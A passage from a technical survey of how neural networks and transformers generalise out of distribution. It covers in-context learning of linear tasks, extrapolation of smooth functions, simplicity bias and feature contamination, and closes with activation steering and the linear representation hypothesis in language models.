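where $n$ is the number of examples in a training prompt and $M$ is the total variance of the task vectors plus that of any label noise. The factor is zero if $\lambda$ is zero, and otherwise approaches 1 as $n$ grows. With long prompts, $A$ therefore becomes a projection. It keeps the part of $w$ that lies in the span of the training tasks, meaning the set of all their linear combinations, and discards the rest.

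### One training subspace or several

Suppose there are two inputs and every training task is a multiple of $(1,0)$, so the answer depends only on $x_1$. The test task is $w=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, at an angle $\theta$ to the training tasks. The model predicts $\cos\theta\,x_1$, but the correct answer also contains $\sin\theta\,x_2$. Since $x_2$ has variance 1, the average squared error is $\sin^2\theta$. The correct answers also have variance 1, so $\sin^2\theta$ is the share of their variance that the model fails to predict. It is 25% at 30°, 75% at 60° and 100% at 90°.

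Now let half of the training tasks be multiples of $(0,1)$ instead. No training task mixes the two inputs, so a task at 30° still has zero density under the training distribution. But the training tasks now span the whole plane, so $A$ keeps all of $w$ and the error is zero at every angle.

Kwon and colleagues prove this for subspaces of any dimension $r$. If all the training tasks come from one subspace and the test subspace is at an angle $\theta$ to it, the error with long prompts is $r\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. If the training tasks come from several perpendicular subspaces, the error is $\sigma^2$ for any test subspace that mixes them.

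They also trained a small transformer from scratch, using the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 20 inputs and five-dimensional subspaces. Its error was close to zero at every angle between the two subspaces when it had trained on both, but grew with the angle, as the formula predicts, when it had trained on only one. This network has several layers and a softmax, so the failure isn't limited to linear attention.

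Training on more subspaces doesn't help outside their joint span. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) tilt the test tasks out of a $q$-dimensional span by an angle $\theta$. The error is then $q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2$, and GPT-2 again matched it. They also find that training on several overlapping subspaces is faster than training on their whole span at once, because the model first learns the directions the subspaces share and then quickly learns the others.

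Covering more directions makes predictions from short prompts less accurate. Suppose there is no noise and training and test prompts both contain $n$ examples. The expression for $A$ then gives an error on the training tasks of $r(r+1)/(n+r+1)$ after training on one subspace and $r(2r+1)/(n+2r+1)$ after training on two. With $r=5$ and $n=100$, these errors are 6% and 10% of the task's variance.

The model does almost as badly in directions that the training tasks hardly use as in directions they never use. In the experiments with linear attention on a single subspace, the task variance was 0.00001 outside the subspace and about 5 in total. The factor for the directions outside it would reach one half only if the training prompts had about 500,000 examples. Fine-tuning can add the missing directions more easily. Kwon and colleagues prove that a rank-$r$ update to the attention weights is enough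 to add an $r$-dimensional subspace, and gradient descent found such updates in their experiments.

### Curved functions with linear coefficients

The span result requires tasks that combine linearly, but the functions themselves can be curved. In another experiment, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-2 a single input between 0 and 1 and answers that were multiples of $\cos\pi x$. The test functions had the form

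$$a\cos\pi x+b\cos2\pi x+c\cos3\pi x.$$

The error grew as the second and third terms became more important. A second model, trained on multiples of each cosine but never on a sum of two, had negligible error on all the mixtures that Kwon and colleagues tested. Hermite polynomials, another family of curves, gave the same pattern.

The shift here is linear because the new task is a linear combination of things seen in training, not because the target is linear in $x$ along the direction of the shift. The inputs don't shift at all. The model only has to find three coefficients, and the correct answer is linear in them.

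### The switch from special to general solutions

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that transformers need a much broader range of training tasks than the span result would require. Ten task vectors can span a ten-dimensional space even if they point in nearly the same direction.

Goddard and colleagues used ten inputs and prompts of 50 examples. Each training task was a vector of length 1 within a fixed angle $\phi$ of a "pole", so the training tasks filled a cap on the surface of a sphere. The cap is a hemisphere at $\phi=90°$ and the whole sphere at 180°. They trained one GPT-2-style transformer for each cap from 15° to 180°, in steps of 15°, and tested each on tasks in narrow bands at every distance from the pole.

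Below about 120°, the models did well inside their cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upwards, they did about equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. With label noise of variance 0.25, this change happened at about 135°.

The models switched at a cap angle of about 120° in both three and ten dimensions, although a 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and 94% in ten. This suggests that the switch doesn't happen simply because hardly any of the sphere remains unseen. Networks with two, three and ten layers also switched at about this angle.

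Weak variation along some directions can explain the failures below 120° only for narrow caps. For linear attention with 50 examples, the factor in directions perpendicular to the pole is 23% for a 15° cap, 77% for a 60° cap and 82% for the whole sphere. Linear attention should therefore generalise almost as well from a 60° cap as from the full sphere, but the real transformer doesn't. One difference from the experiments by Kwon and colleagues is that their training tasks always included $-w$ as often as $w$, while a cap lies mostly on one side. A nonlinear transformer can treat the two sides differently, much as a ReLU network needs data on both sides of the origin while linear regression doesn't.

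Every training task vector had length 1, but models trained on a cap at least about 45° wide also had low error on shorter vectors from the same range of angles.

Generalisation depends on the number of distinct training tasks as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models, each on between 4 and 2,048 distinct tasks. With too few tasks, models fitted the training tasks but failed on new ones, even those from inside the cap. With enough tasks from a narrow cap, they generalised only inside it. They generalised everywhere only when the tasks were both numerous and widely spread.

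The switch also appeared with nonlinear functions. It came at about 135° when the answer was only the sign of $w\cdot x$. When each task was a small ReLU network with three inputs and twelve weights, the angle depended on how Goddard and colleagues sampled the weights. It was about 60° when all twelve came from one sphere, and about 135° when each layer's weights came from a separate sphere.

### Why the optimal predictor fails outside the cap

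Success at the opposite pole is surprising because the best possible predictor for the training tasks would fail there. This Bayesian predictor starts with the distribution of training tasks, gives more weight to tasks that fit the prompt, and predicts with the weighted average. Tasks outside the cap start with zero probability, and no evidence can raise that probability.

For example, suppose the cap extends 120° from its pole and the test task lies 175° from the pole. With many examples, the Bayesian average settles near the best-fitting vector in the cap, which is about 55° from the correct vector. For two vectors of length 1 at that angle, the average squared error is $2-2\cos55°\approx0.85$, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Least squares, which assumes nothing about $w$, recovers $w$ exactly from ten noise-free examples.

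The transformer generalises because it doesn't learn the Bayesian predictor. Above the switch, Goddard and colleagues found that the transformer's error resembled that of least squares, although it never reached exactly zero. Training does little to favour one predictor over the other. Without noise, ten examples determine $w$, so the two predictors agree on every training task from then on. Knowing the cap can help only earlier in the prompt, and it helps little when the cap covers most of the sphere. With noise, knowing the cap helps for longer, which may be why the switch comes later.

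Goddard and colleagues found that models trained on tasks from a narrow cap beat least squares on short prompts from inside that cap. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for tasks confined to a subspace, where specialising improves performance in distribution but reduces robustness outside it.

### Which new tasks are hardest

The projection argument separates directions that the training tasks use from those they don't. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculate the error of linear attention when the tasks vary by different amounts in every direction. Let $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ be the covariance matrices of the training and test tasks. The part of the error that depends on their alignment is proportional to

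$$\operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal K),$$

where $\mathcal K$ has the same main directions as $C_{\text{train}}$ but ranks them in the opposite order. Test tasks therefore cost most along the directions in which the training tasks varied least. This closely resembles the trace formula for linear regression, with task vectors in place of inputs. The matrix $\mathcal K$ replaces the inverse covariance because the model sees only a limited number of tasks and examples.

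The measure also tracked the error of a two-layer transformer with softmax attention. When Letey and colleagues varied the test tasks, the rank correlation between the two was 0.99. For the simpler $\operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}}C_{\text{train}}^{-1})$ it was 0.96, so from the two covariance matrices alone we can predict quite well which task shifts are hard.

Letey and colleagues found that training on more distinct tasks could increase the error on test tasks along the weak directions of the training distribution. Presumably the model learns more accurately which directions rarely matter, and suppresses them more. Training on a distribution that differs from the test distribution can also work better than matching it. When distinct training tasks are scarce, concentrating them in the main directions reduces the error on more varied test tasks, up to a point.

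### Shifts in the inputs

Linear attention is much less robust when the inputs shift. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that gradient descent on a single layer leads to a matrix $A$ close to $\Lambda^{-1}$, where $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the training inputs. The training tasks varied equally in all directions, and with long prompts the model handles any task vector, as the span result would suggest.

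The prediction formula contains $w$ once but each example's input twice, once directly and once through its answer. Doubling $w$ therefore doubles both the prediction and the correct answer. Doubling every input, including the query, also doubles the correct answer but multiplies the prediction by eight, making it four times too large. In general, scaling the inputs by $c$ multiplies the prediction by an extra factor of $c^2$. Least squares on the same prompt would not introduce this factor.

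The same calculation works for each direction separately. If the inputs had variance $\lambda$ along a main direction in training and have $\lambda'$ in the test prompt, the model multiplies that part of the answer by $\lambda'/\lambda$. If the variance is 0.01 in training and 1 in testing, that part is 100 times too large. A task direction missing from training contributes nothing to the prediction, so the model loses at most that part of the answer. Kwon and colleagues analyse training inputs that lie almost entirely in a subspace, with a small variance $\epsilon$ outside it, and find that the error after a shift out of the subspace grows as $1/\epsilon^2$.

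Less variance also causes errors, unlike in ordinary linear regression. If $\lambda'$ is a quarter of $\lambda$, the prediction is a quarter of what it should be.

The layer does much better if only the query shifts. $w$ can still be inferred from the examples, and the prediction is linear in the query, so it stays accurate however far out the query lies. But the examples must cover the query's direction. Zhang and colleagues note that the layer predicts zero for a query perpendicular to all of them.

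A single layer still predicts poorly after training on varied inputs. Zhang and colleagues gave every training prompt its own input variances, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. One fixed matrix can't undo a covariance that changes with each prompt, and with long prompts the average prediction was a third of the correct value.

Larger transformers can adapt better. A GPT-2 model trained with input variances of 1 also did well when the variances differed between prompts but averaged 1. It failed when they averaged 4 or 9. Training on varied inputs improved it, but it still didn't match least squares when the variances averaged 9. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also reports that training with random variances improved how well models handled input shifts. Goddard and colleagues found a switch for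 inputs too, at a cap of about 105°, but it was less clear-cut than the one for tasks. They suggest that inputs may differ because the model receives them directly but has to infer the task.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, error jumped when test prompts contained more examples than any training prompt. They suspect the cause is GPT-2's position markers. The model learns a separate marker for each place in the prompt, so markers for places that never occurred in training keep their random starting values.

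A model with softmax attention can fail on new inputs even when they lie in the span of its training inputs. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts whose inputs come from a small set of perpendicular vectors. The model has to find earlier examples with the same vector as the query and copy their answer. Suppose the training vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the test vectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which span the same plane. The training vectors differ only along $(1,-1)$, and according to the theory, the model uses that direction to tell them apart and ignores the direction they share, $(1,1)$. A query of $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ therefore works as well as in training. A query of $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ has no component along $(1,-1)$, so the model attends equally to both test vectors and returns the average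 of their answers, which is no better than random guessing.

Small rotations are harmless in this theory, and the error depends on how each test vector relates to all the training vectors. So the angle between two subspaces can summarise the danger of a task shift for linear attention, but not the danger of an input shift for softmax attention.

### Functions outside the training class

Zhang and colleagues also allow answers that aren't linear in the inputs. With long prompts, linear attention then does about as well as the best linear predictor for that prompt. But that predictor may be useless. For example, if the answer is $x_1^2$ and the inputs are standard Gaussian, its weights are all zero. A transformer can therefore tolerate such a task shift, in the sense of matching the best linear predictor, without learning anything about the task.

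Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, found the same limitation in GPT-2 models trained on functions of 20 variables. They trained separate models on linear functions, weighted sums of squared inputs, and two-layer ReLU networks, then tested each on the other two classes. Given enough examples in the prompt, each model's error approached that of a function from its own training class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. The linear-function model's error also spiked at exactly 20 examples, as happens in linear regression when there are as many examples as weights.

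They then trained one model on all three classes. It did about as well as the best of the three separate models on square roots, cubics, sigmoid networks and combinations of linear and quadratic functions. The best separate model was always the one trained on ReLU networks. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with Gaussian tasks, the prediction favours training tasks that fit the prompt well and whose inputs resemble the prompt's.

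The result for linear-plus-quadratic functions is hard to reconcile with the cosine experiment. The mixed model was trained on both linear and quadratic functions, so their sums lay in the span of its training tasks. If it had combined them freely, it should have beaten every model trained on one class. Wang and colleagues also cite experiments by Yadlowsky and colleagues in which transformers struggled with weighted averages of functions from different training classes. One possible reason is that the cosine mixtures have only three coefficients to find, while a linear-plus-quadratic function of 20 inputs has 40. Another is that the mixed model had ReLU networks available as a good approximation. Neither experiment tests these explanations, so the evidence for the span result is stronger for small families of functions than for large ones.

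Language models can appear to succeed on new tasks by retrieving answers from the prompt. If a prompt labels positive reviews "foo" and negative ones "bar", a model can label a new review by finding a similar one in the prompt and copying its label. Wang and colleagues built a numerical version of this task. Models trained with enough different labels could use labels they had never seen, as long as a linear function still determined which inputs shared a label. When a quadratic function determined this instead, the models failed even though the correct label appeared in the prompt.

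They also tested Llama-3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-weight language model from 2024. A random linear map assigned each word's embedding to one of ten labels, and the model had to infer the map from examples. Its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the same ten word–label pairs repeated throughout the prompt, so that it could copy the answer. A GPT-2 model trained on the version without repeated pairs learned it, so the task was learnable. Much larger current models may do better, but the experiment separates copying from learning a new rule.

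Theory for nonlinear tasks is more recent. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly studied how well a transformer can learn one fixed function, rather than how a single transformer learns unseen nonlinear functions from examples. In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) construct transformers whose attention layers multiply inputs together to form polynomial or spline features, then perform regression on those features. They bound the error in terms of the prompt length and the number of training prompts. Because the regression is linear in the features, such a transformer can learn a new nonlinear function only if the features can express it.

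## Why shifts in smooth or simple features do less harm

Most of the safe directions described so far depend on a linear or additive target. A curved target can also be safe to extrapolate if it is very smooth along the direction of the shift. A model may also tolerate larger shifts in features that are easy to learn, because it learns them more accurately. But networks often rely on easy features even when those features are misleading.

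### How far a smooth function can be extended

Adcock and colleagues consider training inputs spread uniformly between −1 and 1 in every coordinate. The test inputs can lie anywhere in a larger box, with coordinate $i$ running from $-\omega_i$ to $\omega_i$. The target must be analytic, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Two analytic functions that agree exactly on an interval agree everywhere. But functions that only nearly agree on the interval can differ widely outside it, as the sine and its Taylor polynomial showed, so the theorem also assumes a bound on the target's size in a region around the training data.

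The number $b_i$ measures how rough the target is along coordinate $i$. For example, $1/(x+11)$ stops being analytic at $x=-11$, ten units past the edge of the training range. If we set the total budget $\varepsilon$ to 1, $b$ is about one divided by that distance, or 0.1. Points where the function stops being analytic also affect $b$ when they are at complex values of $x$, so a function can look smooth on the real line and still have a large $b$.

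Extending the coordinates uses up the budget, and extrapolation is guaranteed to work if

$$\sum_i b_i\left(\zeta(\omega_i)^{2/p-1}-1\right)<\varepsilon,\qquad \zeta(\omega)=\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1}.$$

The rate parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the error falls. With $m$ training examples, the largest error anywhere in the box falls as $m^{1-1/p}$, apart from logarithmic factors. (With infinitely many inputs, the terms $b_i\,\zeta(\omega_i)^{2/p-1}$ must also shrink fast enough as $i$ grows.)

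If $p=1/2$, the error falls roughly as $1/m$ and the exponent $2/p-1$ is 3. Widening a coordinate's range by 25% gives $\zeta(1.25)=1.25+0.75=2$, which multiplies the coordinate's term by $2^3=8$. The term grows from $b$ to $8b$, and the increase of $7b$ uses 0.7 of the budget if $b=0.1$ and 0.07 if $b=0.01$. Using 0.7 of the budget on a single coordinate extends its range to 1.25 times its original width if $b=0.1$, 2.19 times if $b=0.01$ and 4.50 times if $b=0.001$.

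A faster rate uses more of the budget. With $p=1/3$ the error falls roughly as $1/m^2$, but the exponent is 5, so the same 25% requires $31b$, which is about three times the whole budget when $b=0.1$.

$\zeta$ appears because it measures how fast polynomials can grow outside the range where we fit them. A polynomial of degree $n$ that stays between −1 and 1 on the training range can reach about $\tfrac12\zeta(\omega)^n$ at $\omega$. At 1.25, a polynomial of degree 10 can reach 512, so an error of 0.001 in the coefficient of such a term becomes an error of 0.5. Low-degree terms grow much more slowly and are enough to describe a target along a coordinate in which it is very smooth. The proof uses a set of polynomials that can approximate the target but can't amplify errors much. As in Dong and Ma's result for additive models, the OOD error is then at most a multiple of the ID error, plus a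 small approximation error.

The guarantee can cover a shift in every coordinate. If $b_i=0.1/i^3$, the penalty for widening the first coordinate by 25% is 0.7, and widening all the others by 25% adds only 0.14, even if there are infinitely many. By contrast, the Wasserstein distance of the same shift grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality", although it depends on the later coordinates being smoother.

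Errors in the training answers weaken the result. If every answer can be off by $10^{-6}$, the guaranteed accuracy with $p=1/2$ is only of order $10^{-4}$, no matter how many examples there are.

### Tests on physical formulas and fluid flow

The wing-weight formula has ten inputs. After rescaling, it stays analytic until the inputs reach between 2.1 and 9 times their training range, except for one input with no limit. Adcock and colleagues extended every range by the same fraction of the available room. Their networks had 15 layers of 150 tanh units and trained on between 10 and 1,280 examples. The error fell as a power of the number of examples at every extension, but more slowly for wider ranges.

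They also give exponents for formulas describing an electrical circuit and a piston. The circuit network's error fell as $m^{-0.40}$ in distribution and as $m^{-0.19}$ when every input range was 30% wider. Ten times as much training data therefore cut the error by about 60% in distribution and by about 35% on the wider ranges. For the piston, the error fell as $m^{-0.44}$ in distribution and as $m^{-0.21}$ when the ranges were 40% wider.

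In the fluid-flow test, a network predicted how a swirling fluid evolves under the Navier–Stokes equations. It was trained on smooth starting states and tested on rougher ones, which have more fine-scale motion. As the training data grew, its error fell more slowly on the rougher states. In a related test, a network trained on flow through smoothly varying porous materials also improved with more data, though slowly, on materials with sharp internal boundaries.

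None of these tests compares smooth coordinates with rough ones, but a polynomial experiment by Adcock and colleagues comes closer. The target function had 32 inputs and was smoother in each successive input. They left the first input's range unchanged and widened the range of each later input by more, up to 16 times the training range for the last. The error still fell as the data grew, even though the theorem doesn't cover a shift this large. The budget condition therefore seems stricter than necessary, at least for this function.

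The theorem covers only specially constructed model classes. Its neural networks imitate polynomials, their hidden weights can take only certain values, and their design depends on how far the test inputs will extend. The theorem doesn't cover the ordinary networks in the experiments, and Adcock and colleagues describe explaining their success as an open problem. A smooth target can't be the whole explanation, since ReLU networks extrapolate even $x^2$ as a straight line. The theorem also divides the number of examples by the fourth power of its logarithm, which is larger than the number itself until there are about 5,500 examples, more than any of the neural-network experiments used.

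### Shifts in the simpler of two features

*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay et al., 2023) studies how accurately a model learns its features when the target is a sum, $f(s)+g(c)$, of a function of a simple feature $s$ and a function of a complex feature $c$. It shows that a model trained by empirical risk minimisation, the standard practice of choosing the functions with the smallest average training error, withstands shifts in $s$ better than shifts in $c$.

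"Simple" here describes the class of functions the model must choose from. The metric entropy of a class is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every function in it to within a given tolerance. A class is simple if its metric entropy grows slowly as the tolerance shrinks. For example, straight lines form a simpler class than arbitrary smooth curves.

Let $\nu_{s,c}$ be the largest density ratio between test and training for any pair of feature values, and let $\nu_c$ be the largest ratio for the complex feature alone. The excess risk in the test is at most

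$$2\left(\nu_{s,c}\,R_f+\nu_c\,R_{\text{train}}\right),$$

where $R_{\text{train}}$ is the excess risk in training and $R_f$ is the part that comes from errors in $f$. The usual bound is $\nu_{s,c}\,R_{\text{train}}$. The new bound is better if the complex feature hardly shifts and $R_f$ is much smaller than $R_{\text{train}}$.

Most of the proof is about why $R_f$ is small. When the two features are correlated, the data can't fully separate $f$ from $g$. If $f$ is too high by some function of $c$, then $g$ can be too low by the same amount, and the sum is still right. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore set aside the part of the error in $f$ that is predictable from $c$, and let $g$ absorb it. The remaining error is uncorrelated with every function of $c$, so errors in $g$ affect it much as random noise would. A simple class has few functions that could fit this noise by accident.

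As a result, the complexity of $g$ affects $R_f$ only through the square of $g$'s error rate. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, $f$ has ten parameters, and the error in $g$ falls only as $n^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $R_{\text{train}}$ is about 0.1, while $R_f$ is about $10/10{,}000+0.1^2=0.011$. If $\nu_{s,c}=50$ and $\nu_c=1$, the usual bound is 5 and the new one is about 1.3.

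The theorem assumes that the correct answer for a given pair of features stays the same, and that $g$ can represent the correction it has to make. Its basic form also requires every test pair to have positive density in training. If $f$ is linear, Simchowitz and colleagues can replace the density ratio with a ratio of variances, much as in linear regression, so the test values of $s$ can lie outside the training support.

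### Birds, faces and a robot arm

The experiments use a more practical definition of simplicity. One feature is simpler than another if, without any shift, a model trained on a task involving it generalises better than a model trained on a similar task involving the other.

The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. Networks trained to recognise the background scored 96% on test images, and networks trained to recognise the bird type scored 88%, though both were perfect on the training images. The background is therefore the simpler feature. Simchowitz and colleagues then varied the share of land backgrounds and the share of waterbirds in the test set, one at a time. The bird classifier's accuracy changed less when the share of land backgrounds shifted than when the share of waterbirds did.

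On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, they trained one network to detect whether a person had at least one of two features, baldness and big lips, and another to detect whether the person had exactly one. Baldness was the simpler feature, with a test accuracy of 98.8%, compared with 71.6% for big lips. Changing the share of bald people harmed both networks less than changing the share of people with big lips. The result was similar for pale skin, the simpler feature (96.7%), and narrow eyes (87.5%).

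In the third test, a simulated robot arm pushed an object to a goal. The object's mass and the damping of the arm's joints varied between runs. Models predicting the arm's next state had a mean squared error of 0.081 when only mass varied and 0.237 when only damping varied, so mass counted as the simpler feature. A network trained on 1,000 expert demonstrations succeeded more often with a wider spread of masses than with a wider spread of damping.

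The robot policy may also have tolerated unusual masses because mass matters less to the task, even if the policy hadn't learned its effect any better than that of damping. Simchowitz and colleagues note that mass matters only while the arm touches the object, whereas damping affects every movement. Shifts in mass and damping also have no common unit for comparison. In a synthetic regression test that avoids some of these problems, the error again grew less when the simpler feature shifted, even for a network without an additive structure.

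Average accuracy on Waterbirds can also hide a dependence on the background. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of images with the usual pairing of bird and background and on 70% of the others. If half of the test birds are waterbirds, and the backgrounds are assigned independently of the birds, its average accuracy is 84% whatever the share of land backgrounds. Adding land backgrounds lowers accuracy on waterbirds and raises it on landbirds by the same amount. To detect the dependence from average accuracy, we have to change how often each bird appears with each background.

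### Why networks favour simple features

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) trained networks on sums of sine waves, and the networks fitted the lower frequencies first, even when the higher frequencies had larger amplitudes. Small random changes to the weights also damaged the high frequencies more than the low ones, which suggests that high frequencies require precise coordination between weights.

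*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) formalizes spectral bias by splitting the remaining error into eigenfunctions of a suitable operator. Spectral bias then means that the low-frequency parts shrink faster during training. In kernel regression, each training step multiplies the part with eigenvalue $\mu$ by $1-\eta\mu$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta\mu$ is 0.1 for a low frequency and 0.001 for a high one, 100 steps almost eliminate the low-frequency error but leave about 90% of the high-frequency error.

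The strength of this bias depends on the architecture. Wu and colleagues show that networks with products learn high frequencies faster than ordinary networks. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) reports that spectral bias also occurs in ordinary image classifiers. Changes to training that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A function that is smoother everywhere is therefore not necessarily better.

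Simplicity bias is the broader tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions and easy features. It helps them generalise in distribution, but it can also make them rely on spurious features, such as the background of a bird photograph, which predict the answer in training but not elsewhere.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats this preference as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description consists of a rule and corrections for the labels the rule gets wrong. Suppose a rule based on the background takes 100 bits to write down and is right 90% of the time, so the corrections average 0.47 bits per label. A rule based on the bird's shape takes 5,000 bits and is always right. The background rule gives the shorter description until there are about 10,400 images. With 1,000 images, its description takes about 570 bits, and with 20,000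 it takes about 9,500.

More data can also make a network more likely to learn an unreliable rule. This happens when the reliable rule is simple but imperfect, a complicated unreliable rule fits the training labels exactly, and the dataset is large enough. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise argues that the value of simplicity bias depends on the type of image task.

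### Learning features unrelated to the label

A feature can do harm even if it is uncorrelated with the label in training. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks. In the paper's model, core features are enough to predict which of two classes each input belongs to, while background features are perpendicular to the core features and vary independently of the class. Training still adds the background features to the network's weights, even with weight decay.

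The reason is that hidden units specialise. Suppose a unit is active on 95% of the inputs from one class and 5% of those from the other, and a background feature averages 0.5 in both classes. Inputs from the favoured class push the unit's weight on that feature up, and inputs from the other class push it down. If the classes are equally common, and ignoring correlations between the feature and the unit's activity, the net push is proportional to

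$$\tfrac12(0.95\times0.5)-\tfrac12(0.05\times0.5)=0.225.$$

In a linear network, every unit always responds to both classes, so the pushes from the two classes cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks don't accumulate background features in this way.

The contamination does no damage in distribution, but in the theoretical test the background features change from positive to negative. They then reduce the input to each contaminated unit and may switch it off, which also removes the core features it carries. During training, the error approaches zero in distribution but not out of distribution.

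Zhang and colleagues looked for the same problem in large networks by training student networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP and other pre-trained models. The students did about as well as their teachers in distribution, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the pre-trained models. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain this, because such correlations should affect the teachers' and students' representations similarly.

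Contamination may be part of the cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because a student can match its teacher on the training images and still differ from it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They added red background pixels, unrelated to the labels, to CIFAR-10 images, and a network trained on these images learned features that showed clear differences in colour.

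They conjecture that pre-training on diverse data keeps the unrelated features but represents them linearly, which makes them interfere less with the useful ones. Their evidence is preliminary.

### When relying on a simple feature helps

A simple feature is safe to rely on only if its relation to the label stays the same. A small linear model illustrates what happens when it does and when it doesn't. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. In training, the input has a shape feature equal to $y$ and a cue equal to $ay$, where $a$ is the cue's strength, so either feature predicts the label perfectly. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the minimum-norm solution, with weights $1/(1+a^2)$ on the shape and $a/(1+a^2)$ on the cue. The table gives the model's output when the correct label is 1.

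| Change in the test | Faint cue ($a=0.5$) | Strong cue ($a=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Cue missing | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cue reversed | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Shape reversed | −0.6 | 0.6 |

A model that relies on the strong cue gets the wrong answer if the cue reverses, but the right one if the shape becomes misleading instead. Removing the cue weakens the output but doesn't change its sign, so a change in how often a cue appears can do much less harm than a change in what it indicates.

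*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found a similar switch in networks trained on handwritten digits with an added spurious pixel. It compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer method that learns different features at more even rates. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because its simplicity bias favoured the digit. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned mainly the pixel, while Muon also learned the digit and so did better.

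These results are compatible with the theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues, which assumes that the answer for each full combination of features stays the same. A bird's type doesn't change when its background does, so Waterbirds can satisfy this assumption even though the link between background and bird type changes. But the guarantee depends on how often the training data break that link. If 5% of the training images and 50% of the test images have the unusual pairing, the density ratio is 10, and a classifier that gets all of those images wrong and no others goes from 5% error to 50%. If no training image has the unusual pairing, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

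The theorem doesn't cover feature contamination, because the background features move to values that never occurred in training and because the ReLU units mix them with the core features instead of adding separate functions of each.

Networks can learn more of the available features if training discourages them from reusing the same ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trains a network, finds the directions that dominate its weights, then trains again while blocking updates along those directions. Repeating this uncovered complex features in a test with extreme simplicity bias. But if the features all predict the training labels equally well, we still need other data or outside knowledge to tell which will remain reliable.

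## Straight-line moves inside language models

Researchers can also shift a network's features without changing its input. In language models they do this by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal state while it processes text.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. The list at a given layer is called the token's activation. Steering replaces an activation $x$ with $x+\alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction of length one and $\alpha$ is the step size. Changing $\alpha$ moves the activation along a straight line, but the model's response need not be linear in $\alpha$.

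According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, write it as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the concept is present, and $b$ is a constant. If this is right, adding a multiple of $d_i$ strengthens one concept and leaves the others nearly unchanged.

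The steered activation is usually one that no text would have produced, so the later layers have to extrapolate. If the model still writes coherent text, changed only in the intended way, those layers have extrapolated sensibly. The hypothesis doesn't guarantee this. If the strength of a concept runs from −3 to 3 on real text, then at a strength of 10 the later layers might continue the trend, level off or produce nonsense. All three are compatible with a perfectly linear encoding between −3 and 3.

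### The argument that networks are almost linear

In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* (2023), Beren Millidge argued that the features inside networks are nearly linear, so people could amplify, remove or mix concepts by vector arithmetic. He called his evidence circumstantial. In some image generators, moving along one internal direction adds sunglasses to a face. Linear classifiers trained on activations, called linear probes, can detect many concepts in a network, and erasing a subspace can often remove a concept. Adding up the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs tends to combine their effects.

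His explanations include gradient descent's tendency to find simple functions and the near-linearity of activations such as ReLU and GELU. A reply to the post suggested another explanation. A model that stores more concepts than it has dimensions can't make all their directions perpendicular, so each active concept slightly disturbs the others. If a later layer's output depends linearly on a concept's strength, a disturbance of 0.1 always changes the output by the same amount. If the output depends on the square of the strength, the same disturbance changes it by 0.01 when the strength is 0 and by 1.01 when it is 5.

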